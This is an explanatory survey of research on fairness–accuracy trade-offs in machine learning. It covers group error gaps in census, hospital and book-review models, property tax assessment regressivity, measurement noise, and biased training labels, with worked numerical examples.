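The first term shrinks as the number of examples n grows, and k_g sets how fast. The second term, δ_g, is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind, due to noise and any persistent bias. A narrowing gap can widen again, because two such curves can cross up to twice. For example, 100/n² + 1 and 50/n are equal at about n = 2 and again at about n = 48, after which the gap between them only widens.

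The first study used US census records on 32,561 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. About 30% of the men and 10% of the women did. The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and it did not use gender as an input. Its overall error rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for men than for women (95% confidence interval ±6.9). It wrongly classed 11.1% of lower-earning men as high earners, compared with 3.3% of lower-earning women. But it missed 44.8% of high-earning women, compared with 38.8% of high-earning men.

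Missed high earners and false alarms both became rarer with more training data. The gap between groups in missed high earners fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gives a gap of about 4 percentage points for missed high earners and about 8 for false alarms. The model's gap in false alarms was already no larger than that, so more records of the same kind would probably not reduce it.

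Noise could explain the remaining gap, but the evidence is rough. One estimation method put the lowest achievable error at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women. Another put it at no more than 4% for men and 2.7% for women. The two methods contradict each other, though both give men the higher upper limit. The researchers also looked for groups with unusually large gaps and found that, among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. They suggest that the inputs explain pay better for male managers than for female managers, and that a finer classification of managerial jobs might help.

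The second study predicted deaths in hospital among 25,879 adult intensive-care patients in Boston, using word frequencies in the clinical notes from their first 48 hours. The model was logistic regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients. When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, it gave the higher risk to the one who died about 81% of the time. Its error differed between five self-reported ethnic groups (p < 0.001). White patients made up about 71% of the data but did not have the lowest error. Hispanic and Black patients had very different error rates even though their death rates were similar, at 10.3% and 10.9%.

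All five groups' errors fell as the training set grew, and some of the gaps between them narrowed. For cancer patients, however, the error rate ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for patients recorded as "Other", and more training data did not reliably reduce it. The researchers recommend collecting new inputs for these patients, such as laboratory results and more detailed histories.

In the third study, a random forest predicted the star ratings of 13,244 book reviews from their text. Only 18% of the reviews were of books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 on these and 0.224 on reviews of books by men. Training on more reviews in the same proportions reduced both errors but not the gap. Extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gives an error of almost zero for both groups (0.0013 and 0.0011), which suggests that noise does not cause the gap. But errors this low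 would also mean that a review's text determines its rating almost exactly, which is hard to believe. In a separate simulation, the researchers found that such limits are difficult to estimate from small samples.

Collecting more reviews of women's books had a much larger effect. The researchers fixed the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939. By the end, the gap had reversed, and a linear regression had a much lower error on women's books than on men's. But the full dataset has more than 10,000 reviews of men's books, so the experiment does not show how many extra reviews of women's books would close the gap in the full dataset.

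### The No-Free-Fairness theorems

*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) presents three theorems about why disparities persist. They concern irreducible error, finite samples and limited models, which correspond roughly to the noise, variance and bias terms above. Than measures disparity by a ratio r, the error outside group B divided by the error in B, so r = 1 means equal errors.

The first theorem assumes that even the best possible rule has an average error of e > 0 in B. If r is at most 1, the overall error of any rule is at least r × e. This is because the overall error is a weighted average of B's error and r times B's error, so it is at least r times B's error, and B's error is at least e. When r is greater than 1, the bound is (1 − p) × r × e, where p is B's share of the population.

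Suppose B makes up 10% of the population and e is 20%. If everyone else has an error of 5%, then r = 0.25 and the bound is 5%, while the true overall error is 6.5%. Equal errors would require an overall error of at least 20%, because everyone else's error would have to rise to B's level.

The theorem implies a trade-off only when the irreducible errors differ between groups, so it does not support Than's conclusion that some trade-off is unavoidable wherever there is irreducible uncertainty. If the best possible rule has an error of 5% in both groups, for example, the most accurate rule is also perfectly equal. Even when the irreducible errors differ, e depends on the available inputs, and better inputs can lower it.

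The third theorem gives the same bound, but e is now the lowest error in B that any model in the permitted class can reach. This error can include noise as well as bias, and a richer class of models can reduce the bias.

The second theorem covers noise-free problems, where some rule is right about everyone. For any sample size n and any learning method, Than constructs a problem in which the expected disparity ratio is at least 1/4. Everyone outside B falls into one of at least 2n equally common types, and a coin flip fixes the correct answer for each type. The n training examples can cover at most half of the types. They give no information about the others, so the model is wrong on those half the time on average, and the expected error outside B is at least 1/4. Since B's error cannot exceed 1, the expected ratio is at least 1/4 too.

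Because a ratio of 1 means equality, a minimum of 1/4 does not rule out equal errors. The construction also needs more types for larger samples, so it does not describe what happens as a single dataset grows. With 1,000 types, 500 examples from outside B would leave about 61% of the types unseen and produce an error of about 30%, while 5,000 examples would reduce the error to about 0.3%. Real data are usually easier, because similar people tend to have similar outcomes and a model can generalise from one type to another. The theorem shows that clean data alone cannot guarantee low error in every group, and that a developer also needs some assumption about how the examples relate to new cases.

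Than also argues that strict fairness can require exponentially many examples, but the argument does not establish that fairness slows learning. Than sets a minimum value c for the denominator of the ratio, so that the ratio does not become very large when B's error is tiny, and then shows that the worst-case overall error is at least (1 − p)c/4. This bound falls very slowly if c shrinks only as fast as 1/log n. But c is part of the measure of disparity and has no effect on training. The bound holds for every c up to 1, and setting c = 1 gives the strongest version: the worst-case error is at least (1 − p)/4 for every sample size. That limit applies to all learning methods, including those that ignore fairness.

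### How estimation error divides between groups

A shared model can create a conflict between groups even when the floor in the third theorem is zero for both. Suppose groups A and B have different true averages, but a model must make the same prediction for everyone. Predicting a group's true average would leave that group with no error beyond the noise, so the floor is zero for each, but no single prediction can match both averages. Fallah and colleagues study this conflict in linear models and what limited data add to it.

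A planner in their model chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 and looks for the shared coefficients that minimise

w × (error in A) + (1 − w) × (error in B).

Setting w to A's population share gives the overall error. If the inputs are group-balanced, as they always are when both groups have equal noise, moving w from 0 to 1 traces out the whole frontier. The weight does not measure fairness, because as w rises from 0, the gap narrows until the errors are equal and then widens in A's favour.

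The following one-input example, which is not from the paper, shows how the weights work. The average square of the input, s, is 1 in group A and 4 in group B. The best coefficient is 1 for A and 2 for B. If both groups share a coefficient β, A's error exceeds its minimum by (β − 1)² and B's by 4(β − 2)². With w = 0.5, the best shared coefficient is 1.8, much closer to B's, because the same distance from a group's best coefficient adds four times as much error in B as in A.

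Now suppose the planner knows s for each group but must estimate the coefficients, with a noise variance of 1. Let v be the variance of the estimated shared coefficient. Estimation adds an expected error of v in A and 4v in B. The table gives approximate values.

| Examples from A | Examples from B | Variance v | Added error in A | Added error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0080 |
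| 200 | 100 | 0.0018 | 0.0018 | 0.0072 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 | 0.0048 |

Extra examples from either group help both, because the same coefficient is used to make predictions for both. But B's added error is four times A's in every row, including the one with equal samples. Sample sizes change v, which both groups share, and only the spread of a group's inputs determines how much error a given v adds for that group. Fallah and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 15 inputs. With 30 examples per group and more widely spread inputs in B, estimation added more error in B. With equally spread inputs and samples of 50 and 30, it added about the same in both.

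These are averages over many possible samples. In a single sample, one group can gain while the other loses. If the estimate in the example is 1.75 instead of 1.8, A's error falls by 0.078 and B's rises by 0.09, while the planner's weighted error rises by only 0.006. Small changes around 1.8 barely affect the weighted error because 1.8 minimises it, but they affect each group's own error much more because neither is at its minimum there. Under the paper's conditions, the chance that a particular group gains is close to one half in large samples.

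The planner can still choose sample sizes that keep the total error low. When the spread of the inputs is known, the best plan is to collect more examples from a group if it has a higher weight, noisier outcomes or more widely spread inputs. With 200 examples in all, the best plan in the one-input case is to collect about 67 from A and 133 from B, which reduces v from 0.0020 to 0.0018. If the planner also has to estimate the spread of the inputs, this adds an error that grows with the square of the difference between the groups' ideal coefficients. Equal samples keep this added error low, so the best plan moves towards equal numbers as this difference grows.

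Ordinary training weights each group by its share of the training examples, so adding reviews of women's books in the book review experiment both provided more information about those books and gave them more weight in the training objective. A developer who wants only the extra information can collect the same reviews and keep each group's original weight.

### Property tax assessments

The largest of these studies tests adding inputs as a remedy for noise. US counties tax homes in proportion to their assessed value, which is meant to match the market price. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* compares assessments with sale prices for 26 million single-family homes sales between 2018 and 2023, in 2,844 of the country's 3,007 counties. In 98% of counties the tax was regressive, meaning that cheaper homes tended to have higher assessments relative to their prices, so their owners paid a higher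 effective rate.

The fairness measure here is the degree of regressivity, which depends on the direction of the errors as well as their size. One such measure, the price-related differential, is the average ratio of assessment to price divided by the ratio of total assessments to total prices. Suppose a $100,000 home is assessed at $110,000 and a $400,000 home at $360,000. The ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, which average 1. Total assessments are 94% of total prices, so the differential is 1/0.94, or about 1.06. The assessment profession accepts values from 0.98 to 1.03.

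Assessments can be regressive even when nobody intends to favour expensive homes. An assessor who knows little about each home estimates values too close to the local average, and so overvalues cheap homes and undervalues expensive ones. The same kind of shrinkage pulled group averages together in the two-average model, but here it creates unfairness.

In the first experiment, the researchers built two linear regressions for each of 2,059 counties, both with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients. One used three characteristics of each home, such as its size and year of construction, and the other added between 1 and 12 more. The researchers trained the models on earlier sales and tested them on the most recent year. Adding characteristics changed both accuracy and fairness by a statistically significant amount in 908 counties, and improved both in 907 of them.

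The second experiment started from current assessments, because those simple models might be worse than what assessors already do. It covered 1,619 counties in states that do not cap annual increases in assessed value. One random forest predicted sale prices from the existing assessment and the date of sale, and a second also used Census data about the neighbourhood, such as education, income and unemployment but not race. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 238 counties. Both improved in 229 of these, and in the other 9 one improved while the other worsened.

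The joint gains therefore occurred in 96% of the counties with significant changes but only 14% of all the counties tested. In ten counties chosen at random from those with significant changes, the average percentage error fell by between 0.4 and 4.8 percentage points. The price-related differential rose by 0.003 in Queens, New York, but fell in the other nine by up to 0.05, which is the width of the whole range that the profession accepts.

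The fairness measure helps to explain why trade-offs were so rare. Another version of it is the slope in a regression of log(assessment/price) on log(price), where a negative slope means that the tax is regressive. Suppose that, among homes with the same predicted log price, the average log price equals the prediction. It follows that the slope is −(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in log prices that the model explains. Raising that share from 60% to 80%, for example, moves the slope from −0.4 to −0.2. For models that meet this condition, greater accuracy always means less regressivity. Greater accuracy does not always shrink the error gap between two groups, however, so the result may not carry over to other measures of fairness.

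Correcting the assessments of only some homes can still improve accuracy while making the tax less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals can make assessments more accurate overall but the tax more regressive, because they mostly remove overestimates of expensive homes.

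The Census data also lowered average assessments in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black, and reduced errors in neighbourhoods of all kinds. But the study has no data on individual owners' race, and it treats sale prices as the true values. It cites earlier research that found homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods were valued at up to 23% less than comparable homes elsewhere. A model that predicted sale prices perfectly would reproduce that difference.

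### Estimating the best attainable frontier

Current property assessments could be much better. In a 2019 survey, only 16% of assessors' offices used automated statistical models. An organisation whose model is already on the accuracy–disparity frontier cannot reduce both error and disparity without better inputs, more data or a richer model, so it is useful to estimate where the frontier lies.

*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a problem of legal evidence. Under US employment law, an employer can defend a practice that disadvantages a protected group by showing a business need for it. The claimant must then show that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same need. For a large AI model, this could mean training another model, which few claimants can afford.

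The researchers derived a scaling law, a formula for how the frontier shifts with the size of the model and the amount of training data. It relates the prediction gap to the logistic (cross-entropy) loss. A claimant trains as few as seven small models, uses them to fit the constants in the formula, then calculates the frontier for a model as large as the employer's. The claimant needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the employer's model and training set.

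The formula gives an upper bound on the lowest loss attainable at each prediction gap. If the employer's model has a higher loss than the bound at the same gap, a better model should exist, but a loss below the bound doesn't show whether one does. The derivation assumes a particular data-generating process, though the formula also fitted simulations that broke some of the assumptions. Cen and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data and at small scale, so their results are weak support for extrapolating to a large commercial model.

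Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, estimate the frontier without training a new model for each point on it. A soft label is the probability that a person has the favourable outcome, given their inputs and group. If this probability is 0.7, the most accurate decision is to approve, which is wrong 30% of the time. The lowest possible error is therefore the average, across people, of the smaller of each soft label and one minus that label.

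To reduce the prediction gap with the smallest increase in error, a decision-maker raises the approval threshold for the group with the higher approval rate and lowers it for the other. The thresholds become 0.5 + m/(2π) and 0.5 − m/(2π) respectively, where π is each group's share of the population and m is the weight placed on reducing the gap. The threshold moves further for a smaller group because each changed decision has a larger effect on that group's approval rate.

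Suppose four people in A have soft labels of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four in B have 0.7, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows the resulting frontier.

| Threshold in A | Threshold in B | Approved in A | Approved in B | Prediction gap | Expected overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 50 points | 26.9% |
| 0.57 | 0.43 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 25 points | 28.1% |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 points | 30.6% |

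The first reduction in the gap reduces accuracy only slightly, because the person in B with a soft label of 0.45 was close to the threshold. The second reduces it by twice as much, because it requires rejecting someone in A who has a 60% chance of the favourable outcome.

Sharma and colleagues proved that their estimates approach the true frontier as the number of accurate soft labels grows. They also tried the method on real data, including the census income records, with soft labels from a logistic regression. On these data, the estimated frontier had lower error at each level of disparity than every method they compared it with. However, if the regression's probabilities are wrong for one group, the estimated frontier will be wrong too. The thresholds differ by group, so an organisation that must apply one rule to everyone may be unable to reach the frontier. The estimate also holds only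 for the inputs used to produce the soft labels. A finer classification of managers' jobs, for example, would change the probabilities and could make a lower error possible at the same gap.

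## Equally noisy measurements that produce unequal errors

Errors in the inputs can affect two groups differently even if both groups' inputs are equally noisy. Khani and Liang (2020) proved this for linear regression in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*. They rule out the usual explanations by assuming unlimited training data, correct outcomes, and the same true relationship between inputs and outcome in both groups. The groups differ only in how their true inputs are distributed.

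### How noise flattens predictions

Suppose an exam measures students' knowledge with some error. A student's true knowledge is z, and the exam score is x = z + u, where u is random noise that averages zero and does not depend on z. Students with very high scores tend to have been lucky as well as knowledgeable, so the best prediction of z is closer to the average than the score is. If the outcome is y = α + βz, least squares with unlimited data finds the slope

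β × σ_z²/(σ_z² + σ_u²)

where σ_z² is the variance of z across the whole population and σ_u² is the variance of the noise. Statisticians call this flattening attenuation. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) gives typical sizes: the slope keeps 99% of its true value if the noise is a tenth as large as the spread of the true input, 90% if it is a third as large, and 50% if the two are equal. Noise in the outcomes has no such effect.

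The formula matches the shrinkage in ridge regression, s/(s + λ), with the noise variance in place of λ. Noisy inputs therefore act like an unintended penalty, and more training examples do not weaken it. The predictor pulls its predictions towards the population average, so it tends to underpredict for a group above that average and overpredict for a group below it.

### Two kinds of loss discrepancy

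Khani and Liang measure the effect with the *statistical loss discrepancy*, the absolute difference between the two groups' average losses. They calculate it for squared error, which gives the error gap, and for the residual (the outcome minus the prediction), which shows whether the predictor underestimates one group more than the other.

The *counterfactual loss discrepancy* compares the expected loss for a person with true input z under each of the two group labels, and averages the absolute difference over the population. It is zero if the predictor does not use group membership.

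In this example, which is not from the paper, the outcome equals the true input. Groups A and B are the same size, and z averages 0 in A and 2 in B. The variance of z within each group is 1, and so is the noise variance. Across the whole population, the variance of z is 2, because the difference between the group averages adds 1 to the variance within the groups.

Without group labels, the slope is 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3 and the prediction is 1 + (2/3)(x − 1). On average this is 1/3 too high for A and 1/3 too low for B, so the statistical discrepancy in residuals is 2/3. The mean squared error is 0.667 in both groups, so the error gap is zero even though the predictor favours A.

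With group labels, the predictor shrinks each score towards the average of the student's own group. It predicts x/2 in A and 1 + x/2 in B. The mean squared error falls to 0.5 and the average bias disappears, but two students with the same score in different groups now get predictions that differ by 1. This gap of 1 is also the counterfactual discrepancy in residuals. For a student whose true input is 2, the expected squared error is 0.25 with the label B and 1.25 with the label A.

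| Scores per student | Group label used | Slope | Average bias (A too high, B too low) | Mean squared error | Difference in predictions at the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 2, averaged | No | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 2, averaged | Yes | 0.67 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.67 |

Using the label also widens the prediction gap from 1.33 to the true difference of 2. In the two-average model, ignoring group membership could be more accurate when data were scarce. Ignoring it is never more accurate with unlimited data, so here the developer faces a trade-off between accuracy and a smaller prediction gap.

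More students would not change any row of the table, but a second exam for each student improves both predictors. Two exams without the label give a lower error than one exam with it. Khani and Liang suggest using repeated measurements to estimate the noise and correct the predictor. In the example, a full correction raises the slope to 1. This removes the average bias in both groups without using the label but increases the mean squared error from 0.667 to 1. A compromise slope of 0.8 gives a bias of 0.2 and an error of 0.72.

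Elzayn and Goldin explain why better accuracy does not guarantee less disparity when outcomes are numbers rather than yes or no. The total disparity in their identity then depends on where the errors fall on the outcome scale and which group is concentrated there. Attenuation makes the predictor underestimate high outcomes, which disadvantages B. A change that improves accuracy mainly where A is concentrated could leave B relatively worse off.

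### Unequal sizes and unequal spreads

The error gap was zero in the example only because the groups had the same size and variance. Let p be B's share of the population, let μ and V be each group's average and variance of z, and let h = σ_u²/(σ_z² + σ_u²) be the share of the variance in scores that comes from noise. Without group labels, Khani and Liang's formula for one input becomes

error_B − error_A = h²β²[(V_B − V_A) + (1 − 2p)(μ_B − μ_A)²].

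If B makes up 10% of the students and nothing else changes, the population average lies close to A's. Predictions are 0.76 too low for B on average and only 0.08 too high for A. The mean squared errors are 1.09 for B and 0.52 for A. Adding the label lowers both to 0.5, so almost all the benefit goes to B.

The label removes the part of the gap that comes from sizes and averages, but not the part that comes from variances. Suppose the groups are again equal in size, but z has variance 0.5 in A and 1.5 in B. A predictor with a separate intercept for each group and one shared slope has errors of 0.375 in A and 0.625 in B. Separate slopes reduce these errors to 0.333 and 0.6, but increase the gap between them from 0.25 to 0.267.

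### Experiments with added noise

Khani and Liang added noise to three real datasets, in which the assumptions of their theory do not hold exactly. The first contains crime rates for 1,994 US communities, which they divided into halves by the white share of the population. The second contains the final grades of 20,798 US law students, whom they compared by race and then by sex. The third contains the final grades of 649 Portuguese secondary-school students, compared by sex. Khani and Liang put all inputs and outcomes on a common scale, trained linear regressions on 80% of the data, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

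Equal noise in every input raised the overall error in all three datasets. The gap in error between groups widened in the crime data, where the groups' outcomes differed in both average and variance. It also widened between white law students, who made up 86% of the total, and other law students, but only when the regression did not use race. It did not widen between men and women in either student dataset, where the groups had similar sizes and variances.

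Without group labels, noise increased the difference in average residuals in every comparison except the one between male and female law students, whose average grades were almost identical. With labels, this difference stayed at zero, but the regression put more weight on group membership as the noise increased. Removing inputs one at a time, which is like making them infinitely noisy, widened the error gap in every comparison except, again, the one between male and female law students.

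These experiments support the prediction about which groups are vulnerable, but they do not show how much of the original gap came from noise, because the researchers added noise to data that already contained an unknown amount.

### When the groups become more alike

Using group labels can cause errors later if the population changes. Suppose the averages of A and B in the example both move to 1. The predictor without labels is immediately right on average for both groups. The one with labels predicts 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B on average, a difference of 1 between groups that are now identical.

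Retraining removes this error slowly. If the developer keeps the old data and adds K equally large batches from the new population, the discrepancy falls to roughly 1/(K + 1) of its original size. In the example, it is still about 0.1 after nine batches. Khani and Liang found the same pattern when they reweighted real data to give the groups equal averages. The discrepancy vanished immediately without labels, but shrank in proportion to 1/K with them.

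The counterfactual measure is open to dispute. Khani and Liang note that some statisticians reject questions about what would happen if a person's race or sex were different, because nobody could change either without changing much else. Some social scientists instead vary how people perceive group membership, for example by changing the name on a CV. The measure also requires knowing z, which a developer normally cannot observe.

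### When one group's measurements are noisier

Noisier measurements in one group create an error gap even when both groups have identical true inputs. This gap comes from the noise term in Chen and colleagues' decomposition. Suppose z has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, but the noise variance is 1 in A and 3 in B. If the groups are the same size, a single regression has errors of 0.56 in A and 0.78 in B. Separate regressions have slopes of 1/2 in A and 1/4 in B, with errors of 0.5 and 0.75.

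Economists have studied this case since the 1970s as a model of hiring. In a 1972 model by Phelps, described in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), an employer responds less to test results from the group with the noisier tests. Aigner and Cain objected in 1977 that both groups still receive the same average wage, so they did not count this as discrimination between groups. However, *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) points out that individuals with the same true ability can fare differently depending on their group. In the example, a person with a true value of 2 gets an average prediction of 1 in A but 0.5 in B, while B's weakest members benefit from the same shrinkage.

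If the employer hires only the top candidates, average predictions no longer determine which group benefits. Hiring everyone with a raw score above 2 selects 7.9% of A and 15.9% of B, because B's noisier scores include more extreme values. Hiring the same number of people using predictions from the separate regressions reverses the rates, to 15.9% of A and 7.9% of B. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) shows that ignoring group membership under-represents the group with less variable estimates whenever the employer selects fewer than half of the candidates. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) cites the opposite result for a decision-maker who corrects for the noise.

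*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) compares both kinds of noise on the census income data. It measures how much precision (the share of selected people who truly have the favourable outcome) falls when fairness is imposed and the number of people selected stays fixed. Adding noise to everyone's inputs made this loss smaller, while adding it only to the disadvantaged group's inputs made it larger. The increase was smaller for equal selection rates than for equal opportunity, which requires selecting the same share of people who truly have the favourable outcome in each group. A model that is already inaccurate has less precision to lose, so the smaller loss under shared noise does not contradict Khani and Liang.

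### The argument that better data would remove the trade-off

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, argue that noisier measurements of disadvantaged groups cause the trade-off between accuracy and equal opportunity. They measure how well a group's inputs separate its favourable and unfavourable outcomes by the *Chernoff information*. If P₀ and P₁ are the distributions of the inputs among people with each outcome, it is

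C(P₀, P₁) = −min log Σ P₀(x)^(1−u) P₁(x)^u

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x and the minimum is over u between 0 and 1. Identical distributions give C = 0, and C grows as they overlap less. The error rate of the best possible rule is at most e^(−C). For two normal distributions with variance σ² and averages a distance d apart, C = d²/(8σ²). Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, have since developed a way to estimate it from real data, which they use to study noise added for privacy.

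Dutta and colleagues assume that both outcomes are equally common and that each group can have its own decision rule. They prove that if the groups have equal Chernoff information, the most accurate rules also satisfy equal opportunity, as measured by the Chernoff bounds on the rates of missed favourable outcomes. If the groups' Chernoff information differs, satisfying equal opportunity in this sense makes the rule for at least one group less accurate.

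In the paper's example, qualified people average 4 on the exam in both groups, while unqualified people average 0 in the privileged group A and 1 in the unprivileged group B. All four score distributions are normal with variance 1, so the Chernoff information is 2 for A and 9/8 for B. The table gives the exact error rates for these distributions, with groups of equal size.

| Pass mark in A | Pass mark in B | Qualified people missed in A | Qualified people missed in B | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error |
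|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 9.1% | 5.7% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 3.7% | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 2.8% | 7.1% | 4.9% |

The first row shows the most accurate rule for each group. Any shared pass mark satisfies equal opportunity, because qualified people have the same distribution of scores in both groups. The most accurate shared pass mark, about 2.3, raises the overall error by only 0.4 percentage points.

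Dutta and colleagues focus on the second row, which leaves A's rule unchanged and lowers B's pass mark to 2. They treat the observed scores as a distorted version of ideal ones. In this approach, which they call mismatched hypothesis testing, the aim is to separate two ideal distributions when only distorted ones are available. They prove that ideal distributions always exist for which the fair rule is also the most accurate. In the example, B's unqualified people would average 0 instead of 1. A pass mark of 2 would then be the most accurate for B, with an error of 2.3%, and the trade-off would disappear.

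### What the argument assumes

Such distributions can exist without describing anyone's true abilities. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal distributions are not unique, and that interpreting them as true abilities assumes both groups are as separable in reality as the more separable group is in the data. They also assume from the start that accuracy and equal opportunity do not conflict for the true abilities.

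A different ideal world fits the example equally well. Suppose B's true scores average 1 and 4, as observed, but have a standard deviation of 0.75, which independent noise from the exam raises to 1. The true scores then have a Chernoff information of 2, equal to A's. The best pass mark for them is 2.5, with an error of 2.3%, whereas a pass mark of 2 has an error of 4.8%. So if ordinary measurement noise made B's scores less informative, the supposedly ideal pass mark of 2 is not the most accurate one.

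The paper also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. The extra people wrongly admitted under the lower pass mark therefore really are unqualified, and the employer still misjudges about 9.1% of B. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (Cooper and Abrams, 2021) argues that it is contradictory to blame past discrimination for distorted data while treating the labels in those data as true. It adds that research that cites noisier measurements as an explanation seldom tests that explanation with data.

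Poe and El Mestari (2023) make the opposite objection in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*. They argue that the trade-off is a real constraint wherever groups differ, and that accuracy and fairness are compatible only if group membership and the outcome are unrelated. For a perfect predictor, such as the error-free lender in the earlier example, the second claim is true if fairness means equal rates of favourable decisions, but not if it means equal opportunity.

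### Collecting more informative inputs

Dutta and colleagues prove that a new input increases a group's Chernoff information if and only if it provides information about the outcome that the existing inputs do not. This case for better measurement does not depend on ideal distributions. Collecting such inputs for the group with less informative data is called active data collection.

In the example, B gets a second score that averages 1 for unqualified people and 2 for qualified ones, again with variance 1. B's Chernoff information rises from 1.125 to 1.25, and its lowest possible error falls from 6.7% to 5.7%. If the rule must still miss only 2.3% of B's qualified people, its error falls from 9.1% to 7.3%. The trade-off becomes milder but remains, because B's scores are still less informative than A's.

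*Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* compares the effects of better information and of favouring the group with the lower average. Both increased the share of that group's qualified members who were accepted. Favouring the group reduced this share in the other group, whereas better information left it roughly unchanged.

Cooper and Abrams object that extra data collection places a burden of surveillance on people whom institutions already watch more closely. Dutta and colleagues reply that job applicants and patients often want to be assessed more closely, such as through an interview or a further medical test, and that an organisation can collect the extra inputs for everyone. This spreads the burden, but it may also make A's data more informative, and then the difference between the groups might not shrink.

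## Training labels that are wrong more often for one group

Dutta and colleagues assumed that the recorded outcomes were correct when they argued that better inputs would ease the trade-off, but recorded outcomes can be wrong more often for one group. For example, a company might train a hiring model on past ratings by managers who may have underrated one group. The same ratings usually serve as test data too, so a model scores higher if it repeats the managers' mistakes than if it avoids them. A fairness constraint can therefore lower accuracy against the recorded labels while raising it against the true ones.

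Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, found conditions under which training with a constraint produces the most accurate possible rule, even though the developer never sees the true labels.

### Blum and Stangl's model

Group B makes up a share p of the population. Each group has its own best rule, and the two rules approve the same share of their groups. Each rule is wrong about a share e (less than half) of the people it approves and the same share of those it rejects, so the two groups have equal base rates. The rules make these mistakes because the inputs don't fully determine the true labels, which describe what people are really like.

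The training data for group A are unbiased, but the data for group B have two kinds of bias. Under-representation bias leaves only a share k₊ of B's qualified people and a share k₋ of its unqualified people in the data. Labelling bias means that a share ν of the remaining qualified people are wrongly labelled "unqualified".

In the model, data is unlimited and the developer can use a different rule for each group. The developer looks for the pair of rules with the fewest recorded errors that satisfies equal opportunity, which means that the true positive rate (the share of qualified people approved) is the same in both groups. The developer has to check this condition on the biased data.

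In this example, which is not from the paper, 800 people from group A and 200 from group B apply for a job. The best rule approves half of each group and misjudges 10% of people. In B, it approves 90 qualified and 10 unqualified applicants, and rejects 10 qualified and 90 unqualified ones. Managers then record a random 60% of B's qualified applicants as unqualified. Of the 100 people in B whom the best rule would approve, 36 are labelled qualified and 64 unqualified. A rule trained on these labels without a constraint therefore rejects everyone in B.

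| Rule | Recorded error in A | Recorded error in B | Recorded overall error | True error in B | True overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest recorded errors (rejects all of B) | 10% | 20% | 12.0% | 50% | 18% |
| Fewest recorded errors with equal opportunity | 10% | 34% | 14.8% | 10% | 10% |
| Reject everyone | 50% | 20% | 44.0% | 50% | 50% |
| Approve everyone | 50% | 80% | 56.0% | 50% | 50% |

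The constraint raises the recorded error by 2.8 percentage points but lowers the true error by 8 points. It also widens the recorded error gap from 10 points to 24, while reducing the true gap from 40 points to zero.

### Why the constraint recovers the best rule

The best pair of rules still satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data. Managers mislabel qualified people in B at the same rate whether or not the best rule would approve them, so the rule's recorded true positive rate in B is 36 out of 40, or 90%, the same as in A.

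Blum and Stangl then show that no other permitted pair of rules has fewer recorded errors. If a rule approves some people the best rule rejects and also rejects some it approves, correcting both kinds of mistake together can reduce recorded errors without changing the true positive rate. The remaining pairs depart from the best pair in only one direction, and by the same amount in both groups. Their recorded error changes linearly with the size of the departure, so the minimum must be at one of the endpoints, which are the best pair, rejecting everyone and approving everyone.

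The best pair wins if both of these conditions hold:

(1 − p)(1 − 2e) + p[(1 − e)k₊(1 − 2ν) − e·k₋] > 0

(1 − p)(1 − 2e) + p[(1 − e)k₋ − e·k₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first condition means that, with both groups combined, recorded positives outnumber recorded negatives among the people the best rules approve. The second means that recorded negatives outnumber recorded positives among the people those rules reject. In the example, the approved people have 396 recorded positives and 104 recorded negatives, and the rejected people have 44 and 456, so A's sound data easily outweigh B's bad data. If nobody is missing, the second condition always holds and the first simplifies to 1 − 2e > 2pν(1 − e). Both conditions hold for any amount of either bias if B is at most a quarter of the population and e is below 1/3, or if B is at most a third and e is below 1/4.

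When the first condition fails, the constraint can make the predictor much less accurate. Suppose the groups are the same size, e is 30% and ν is still 60%. Without the constraint, the trained predictor rejects everyone in B and has a true error of 40%. With the constraint, it rejects everyone in both groups, and the true error rises to 50%.

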